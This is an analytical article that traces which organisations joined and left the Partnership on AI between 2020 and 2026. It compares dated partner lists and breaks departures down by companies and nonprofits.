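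Even so, one industry participant thought voluntary commitments were ineffective at motivating action "of any kind", which is close to what Access Now had argued when it joined. A civil society participant said, "PAI is ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy." That person still saw "just enough distance" between the two for PAI to be useful, because PAI understood that it would lose its reason to exist if it did too much of what industry wanted.

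## Who has joined and left since 2020?

Besides Baidu and Access Now, 21 organisations, 14 of them companies, disappeared from PAI's partner lists between January 2020 and the end of 2025. PAI still grew from 94 listed partners to 141 over that period, and it kept all its founding companies.

### How to tell that a partner has left

The Partnership on AI (PAI) announces new partners but not departures, so finding most exits means comparing dated lists of partners. The most useful lists are in PAI's annual reports. PAI published one report in January 2020 and the next in February 2021, and later reports contain lists for 2023, 2024 and 2025. For the early years, eBay's May 2017 announcement, *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives*, names 22 organisations that joined at the same time.

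If a name is on one list and missing from the next, the partner probably left at some point in between. Sometimes, though, the partner had not left at all, because PAI's lists have gaps:

- The January 2020 list has 94 names, although PAI claimed more than 100 partners in the same report.
- A copy of the Partnership on AI's website from about 2021 omits Google and Facebook, which never left. It is good evidence of who was still a partner, but not of who had gone.
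- The 2023 list, in the Partnership on AI's *Meeting the Moment*, has no media partners. Even the BBC is missing, though its research director was then vice-chair of PAI's board.
- The 2024 list, in the Partnership on AI's *Principles to Practice*, has only 118 names, against a stated total of 128. The Ford Foundation and the Future of Life Institute are among those missing, and both are back on the 2025 list.

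Members can also appear to have left when they have only changed their names. Facebook became Meta, the data-labelling company Samasource became Sama, and the law firm Allen & Overy became A&O Shearman.

PAI's profile pages for individual partners are less reliable than the lists. In 2025, PAI still had a profile for *The New York Times*, which is not on that year's list.

The 2025 list seems to be complete. The Partnership on AI had 128 partners at the end of 2024 and added 13 in 2025, for a total of 141, which matches the number of names on its list of partners. This also suggests that no partner left during 2025.

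### The departures

The table covers every exit that these lists show, except those of Baidu and Access Now. It includes four organisations that had probably left before 2020. The lists don't include reasons for the exits, so the last column contains related facts that may help explain or date them.

| Organisation | Last list or report with the name | First full list without it | Related facts |
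|---|---|---|---|
| eBay, SAP, Zalando | May 2017 | January 2020 | – |
| Human Rights Watch | May 2017 | January 2020 | A newsletter still called it a member in June 2020 |
| Cogitai, Health Catalyst, PayPal | January 2020 | February 2021 | – |
| Element AI | January 2020 | February 2021 | ServiceNow agreed to buy it in November 2020 |
| EY (Ernst & Young) | January 2020 | February 2021 | Has a PAI profile dated January 2024 |
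| Salesforce | January 2020 | February 2021 | Was working on a PAI committee in 2025 |
| Doteveryone | January 2020 | February 2021 | Closed in 2020 |
| UNI Global Union | January 2020 | February 2021 | A former official joined PAI's board in 2025 |
| Amnesty International | October 2020 (VentureBeat) | February 2021 | – |
| Accenture, SoftBank | February 2021 | 2023 | – |
| Affectiva | February 2021 | 2023 | Smart Eye bought it in 2021 |
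| Essence Global | About 2021 | 2023 | Merged with another media agency in 2023 |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | About 2021 | 2023 | – |
| Center for Human Rights Science, Carnegie Mellon | About 2021 | 2023 | – |
| First Draft | About 2021 | 2023 | Closed in 2022 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | About 2021 | 2023 | Closed in April 2024 |
| *The New York Times* | About 2021 | 2025 | Also missing from the incomplete 2024 list |
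| McKinsey, Samsung | 2023 | 2025 | Also missing from the incomplete 2024 list |
| Inflection AI | 2023 | 2025 | Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 |

Several of these organisations closed or were taken over rather than deciding to leave. Doteveryone, a British think tank on responsible technology, and First Draft, which worked against misinformation, shut down. Larger companies bought the start-ups Element AI and Affectiva.

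The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, is a less certain case. It is missing from PAI's list for 2023, although it stayed open until April 2024. PAI published that list in 2024, so it may have left the institute out because of the closure.

Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, survived but changed completely. Its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who had once held DeepMind's seat on PAI's board, was among those who moved to Microsoft. The remaining company probably had less use for a forum on developing AI models.

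The other organisations carried on without PAI, though in some cases the break was only partial. Salesforce is missing from every list after January 2020, but in PAI's report on 2025, Paula Goldman, who leads Salesforce's work on ethical use, praised the "vital" collaboration on PAI's Enterprise AI Steering Committee. The committee guides PAI's work on how businesses use AI, so a company can evidently help shape that work without being a partner. A company's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that it quarrelled with PAI.

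EY may have left and rejoined. The Partnership on AI posted a profile of the firm in January 2024, on the same day as Inflection's and a month before those of Capital One and Prolific. Those three companies had all joined recently. But EY is missing from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 membership lists, so if it did rejoin, it did not stay long.

The lists cannot confirm that *The New York Times* left because of its December 2023 lawsuit against two other partners, OpenAI and Microsoft. PAI had reclassified the newspaper as a media partner by February 2021, and the 2023 list includes no media partners, so it could have left long before it sued. The 2024 and 2025 lists both include the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the Associated Press, so the newspaper's absence from them is unlikely to be an oversight.

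It is unclear when Human Rights Watch left. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, the newsletter by DeepLearning.AI, still called it a member in June 2020, but PAI's own list had omitted it that January. That list was missing at least a few names, so the newsletter could be right. Human Rights Watch had certainly left by February 2021, when PAI's list did not include it and had exactly as many names as PAI's stated total of 98 members.

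### Companies left more often than nonprofits

Of the 21 companies on PAI's January 2020 member list, 12 had gone by the end of 2025, including Baidu. The nine that remained were Intel, Sony and the seven founding companies (counting Apple, and counting Google and DeepMind separately). These figures exclude OpenAI and *The New York Times*, which PAI later moved out of its industry category.

The nonprofits and universities were far more loyal:

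| Partners in January 2020 | Number | Gone by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Founding companies | 7 | 0 |
| Other companies | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| Nonprofits and universities | 71 | 6 (8%) |

The group that joined in May 2017 followed the same pattern. Of its eight companies, only Intel and Sony were still partners in 2025, compared with 11 of its 14 nonprofits.

Money is a likely reason for the difference, since only companies have to decide every year whether PAI is worth paying for. Nonprofits can stay on the list without doing anything, so their continued membership is weaker evidence of satisfaction than a company's.

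These figures also make Baidu's exit look less unusual. Six other companies, none of them Chinese, disappeared from the list in the same 13 months, during which the pandemic began: Cogitai, Element AI, EY, Health Catalyst, PayPal and Salesforce. Element AI may have left because it was taken over, but tension between the United States and China is an unlikely reason for any of the six exits. These exits give some support to the view that Baidu was one of several companies that no longer found PAI worth the money.

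### Which nonprofits left, and which stayed

Apart from three that closed, only five nonprofit or academic partners left after January 2020: Access Now, Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), UNI Global Union and the Carnegie Mellon centre. All five do work related to people's rights: the first three campaign for them, UNI is an international federation of trade unions, and the centre applies science to human rights work. PAI kept every think tank, professional society and UN agency from the January 2020 list that was still operating.

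If VentureBeat was right that Amnesty was still a member in October 2020, Amnesty left within about four months of Access Now's resignation. Like Access Now, Amnesty and EFF had backed bans on facial recognition, so it is plausible that they shared its frustration. But the timing is approximate, and a rights group might also leave because it has too few staff to attend meetings.

After UNI left PAI, its former representative Christina Colclough joined PAI's board. Five years earlier, as a UNI director, she had praised PAI in its January 2020 report.

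Other critics of the industry have stayed throughout. The ACLU, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, and the research institutes AI Now and Data & Society are on the lists for January 2020, February 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. WITNESS and Upturn, which works on technology and justice, are also on all five lists.

Some of them take an active part in PAI's work. In 2024 Amba Kak of AI Now and Janet Haven of Data & Society sat on PAI's committee on AI and philanthropy, alongside people from Google's charitable arm and Amazon's cloud business. United for Respect, a group that organises retail workers, endorsed PAI's guidelines on sharing the economic gains from AI. Even rights groups that agree on banning facial recognition have evidently reached different conclusions about whether PAI is worth their time.

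### Who joined

Of the 141 partners at the end of 2025, 66 were not on the January 2020 list. Only 12 of the 66 are companies, and they differ from the ones that founded PAI. Most of the founders build AI systems for others to use. The newcomers include:

- two banks, Capital One and JPMorganChase
- the payments company Mastercard
- Ingka Group, the largest operator of IKEA stores
- the law firm A&O Shearman
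- the advertising group Interpublic

These businesses mostly use AI in other lines of business, and PAI sought them out. When Ingka joined in September 2024, the announcement argued that the conversation about AI benefits from including companies that adopt it (reproduced in Omidyar Network's *Partnership on AI welcomes Demos, Ingka Group*, 2024).

PAI's work changed as they joined. In April 2025 PAI began an initiative to guide large organisations in adopting AI, and in February 2026 it announced a forum on the same subject with JPMorganChase, ahead of an international AI summit in India. This work gives PAI a way to influence how banks and retailers use AI on customers and staff, but it does not directly change how developers build the models.

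Four of the new companies sell services connected with AI. Credo AI makes software for governing AI systems, Resaro tests them, and Prolific recruits people for research and AI training. Invisible Technologies supplies training for AI models, and its customers include Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to the Partnership on AI's October 2025 announcement. These firms know a lot about how AI works in practice, but they may gain customers if PAI recommends more testing or oversight.

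The remaining two, Adobe and Intuit, make software. Adobe joined to work on misleading online content, as its general counsel explained in the Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021).

The nonprofits that joined are more varied. The Korea AI Safety Institute, Mila and Thorn all joined in October 2025. The Korea AI Safety Institute represents the South Korean government in dealings with similar institutes abroad. Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, a Montreal research centre with more than 1,300 researchers. Thorn, which works to protect children from sexual abuse, had already written a case study for PAI's synthetic media framework in 2024, so for some organisations membership follows from earlier work with PAI.

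News organisations kept joining even though *The New York Times* left. The Associated Press was one of six new partners that the Partnership on AI (PAI) announced together, and the Online News Association followed in 2024. PAI also expanded outside the United States. In October 2023 it added five partners, including Data Privacy Brasil, Alliance for Africa's Intelligence and Allen & Overy, according to *PAI Welcomes New Global Partners*.

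Eight of the newcomers mainly make grants or invest for social benefit: the Ford, MacArthur, Surdna, MetLife, Annie E. Casey and Skoll foundations, Omidyar Network and Google.org. Google.org is Google's charitable arm, so the number of non-company partners overstates how many are independent of companies.

Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, is not on the 2025 list, the 2023 list or any earlier one, so there is no sign that it ever joined and left. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was on PAI's first board while he worked at OpenAI. The developers xAI, Mistral and Cohere are also missing from the 2025 list. PAI still has Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, but after Inflection left, it had no leading model developer that had joined since 2020.

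### How the totals changed

| Date | Partners | For-profit or industry partners, as PAI counted them | Companies, without OpenAI and *The New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 94 names | 23 | 21 |
| February 2021 | 98 | 17 | 16 |
| End of 2021 | 95 | 15 | not known |
| 2023 | 119, without media partners | 19 | 19 |
| 2024 | 128 | not given | not known |
| 2025 | 141 names | not given | 21 |

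Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) reports 23 for-profit members, the same number as on PAI's January list. In 2023 PAI had 19 industry partners, four fewer, but half of that drop came from moving *The New York Times* to its media category and OpenAI to civil society. Excluding those two, the number of companies fell sharply in 2020, recovered slowly and was back to its original level by 2025.

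The last column otherwise follows PAI's own labels, which are not always consistent. PAI's report on 2023 lists Fairly AI, which sells AI governance tools, under civil society, while PAI's website lists it under industry. Counting Fairly AI as industry would add one company to the 2023 and 2025 figures.

Almost all of PAI's growth since 2020 has come from organisations that are not companies. Companies fell from 22% of the January 2020 list to 15% of the 2025 one, which by numbers alone is the opposite of an industry takeover. Some newcomers, such as Capital One and the Ford Foundation, have directors on the board that approves PAI's strategy, though the founding companies still have most of the corporate seats.

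### Changes in 2026

Five more organisations joined in spring 2026: the law firm DLA Piper; the Spanish research foundation ELLIS Alicante, which announced its membership on 2 April; the Open Library Foundation; MLCommons, which develops standard tests for AI systems; and Windfall Trust, which works on spreading the economic benefits of AI.

Windfall's founder, Adrian Brown, gave the most specific reason for joining. He told the Partnership on AI that its reach across industry, labour and civil society made it one of the few organisations able to turn plans for AI's economic effects into "coordinated action".

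With these five, PAI should have had 146 partners. In June, PAI's *Our Partners* gave the total as 142. Either at least four partners had left since the end of 2025, or PAI had not yet added all the new ones to its count. PAI announced no new partners or departures in the headlines of its posts from 10 July to 1 September 2026.
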